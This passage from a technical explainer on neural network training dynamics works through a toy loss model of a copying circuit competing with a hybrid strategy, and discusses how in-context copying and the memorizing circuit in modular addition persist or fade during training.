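$$\big[(1-abc)^2+\mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2+\alpha\,a^2d^2 .$$

Here $a$ is the first-layer part used for copying, $d$ is its hybrid counterpart, and $b$ and $c$ are shared. The constant $\mu$ makes copying slightly worse in the long run, and $\alpha$ penalizes having both strategies at once. The researchers set both constants to 0.1.

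Suppose $b=c=1$. With only copying ($a=1$, $d=0$), the loss is 0.1, and with only the hybrid strategy ($a=0$, $d=1$), it is zero. If $d$ grows while $a$ takes its best value at each point, the loss falls to 0.048 at $d=0.5$ and 0.029 at $d=0.8$, so there is no barrier. With $\alpha=1$, there is a barrier of about 0.06 if $b$ and $c$ stay fixed. But if the product $bc$ doubles while $a$ and $d$ halve, the outputs stay the same and the last term becomes sixteen times smaller. The loss can then fall all the way to zero, so the shared parts provide a way around the barrier.

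In the model, copying also lasts if $\mu$ is zero, because it is then as good as the hybrid strategy in the long run and forms faster. The researchers imitated this by making a picture in the input identical to the one to be identified, which makes matching easier. Copying then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network, though it had not faded completely there even with ordinary data.

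### Cost, routes and removal

In modular addition, the memorizing circuit raises the training loss only through the weight penalty. The evidence that in-context copying raises the loss is indirect. The training loss kept falling as copying faded, and copying persisted when the training data no longer put it at a disadvantage. No one directly measured how much either circuit raises the loss in a trained transformer.

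The total loss fell in modular addition, so at least one route to the general circuit has no substantial barrier. The training loss also fell as copying faded, but those networks trained on minibatches, so noise may have carried them over small barriers. A barrier could still have blocked the networks that started from random weights on small datasets and ended with a worse solution. Varma and colleagues did not look for low-loss paths from those networks to the better ones.

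Ordinary training removed most of the memorizing circuit in Nanda and colleagues' main network by about epoch 14,000, but removal could take millions of epochs near the critical dataset size. The shift from copying to the hybrid strategy took roughly 500,000 steps with 32 sequences per step. Training dismantled only the first-layer half of the copying circuit, and the second-layer heads kept working as part of the circuit that replaced it.
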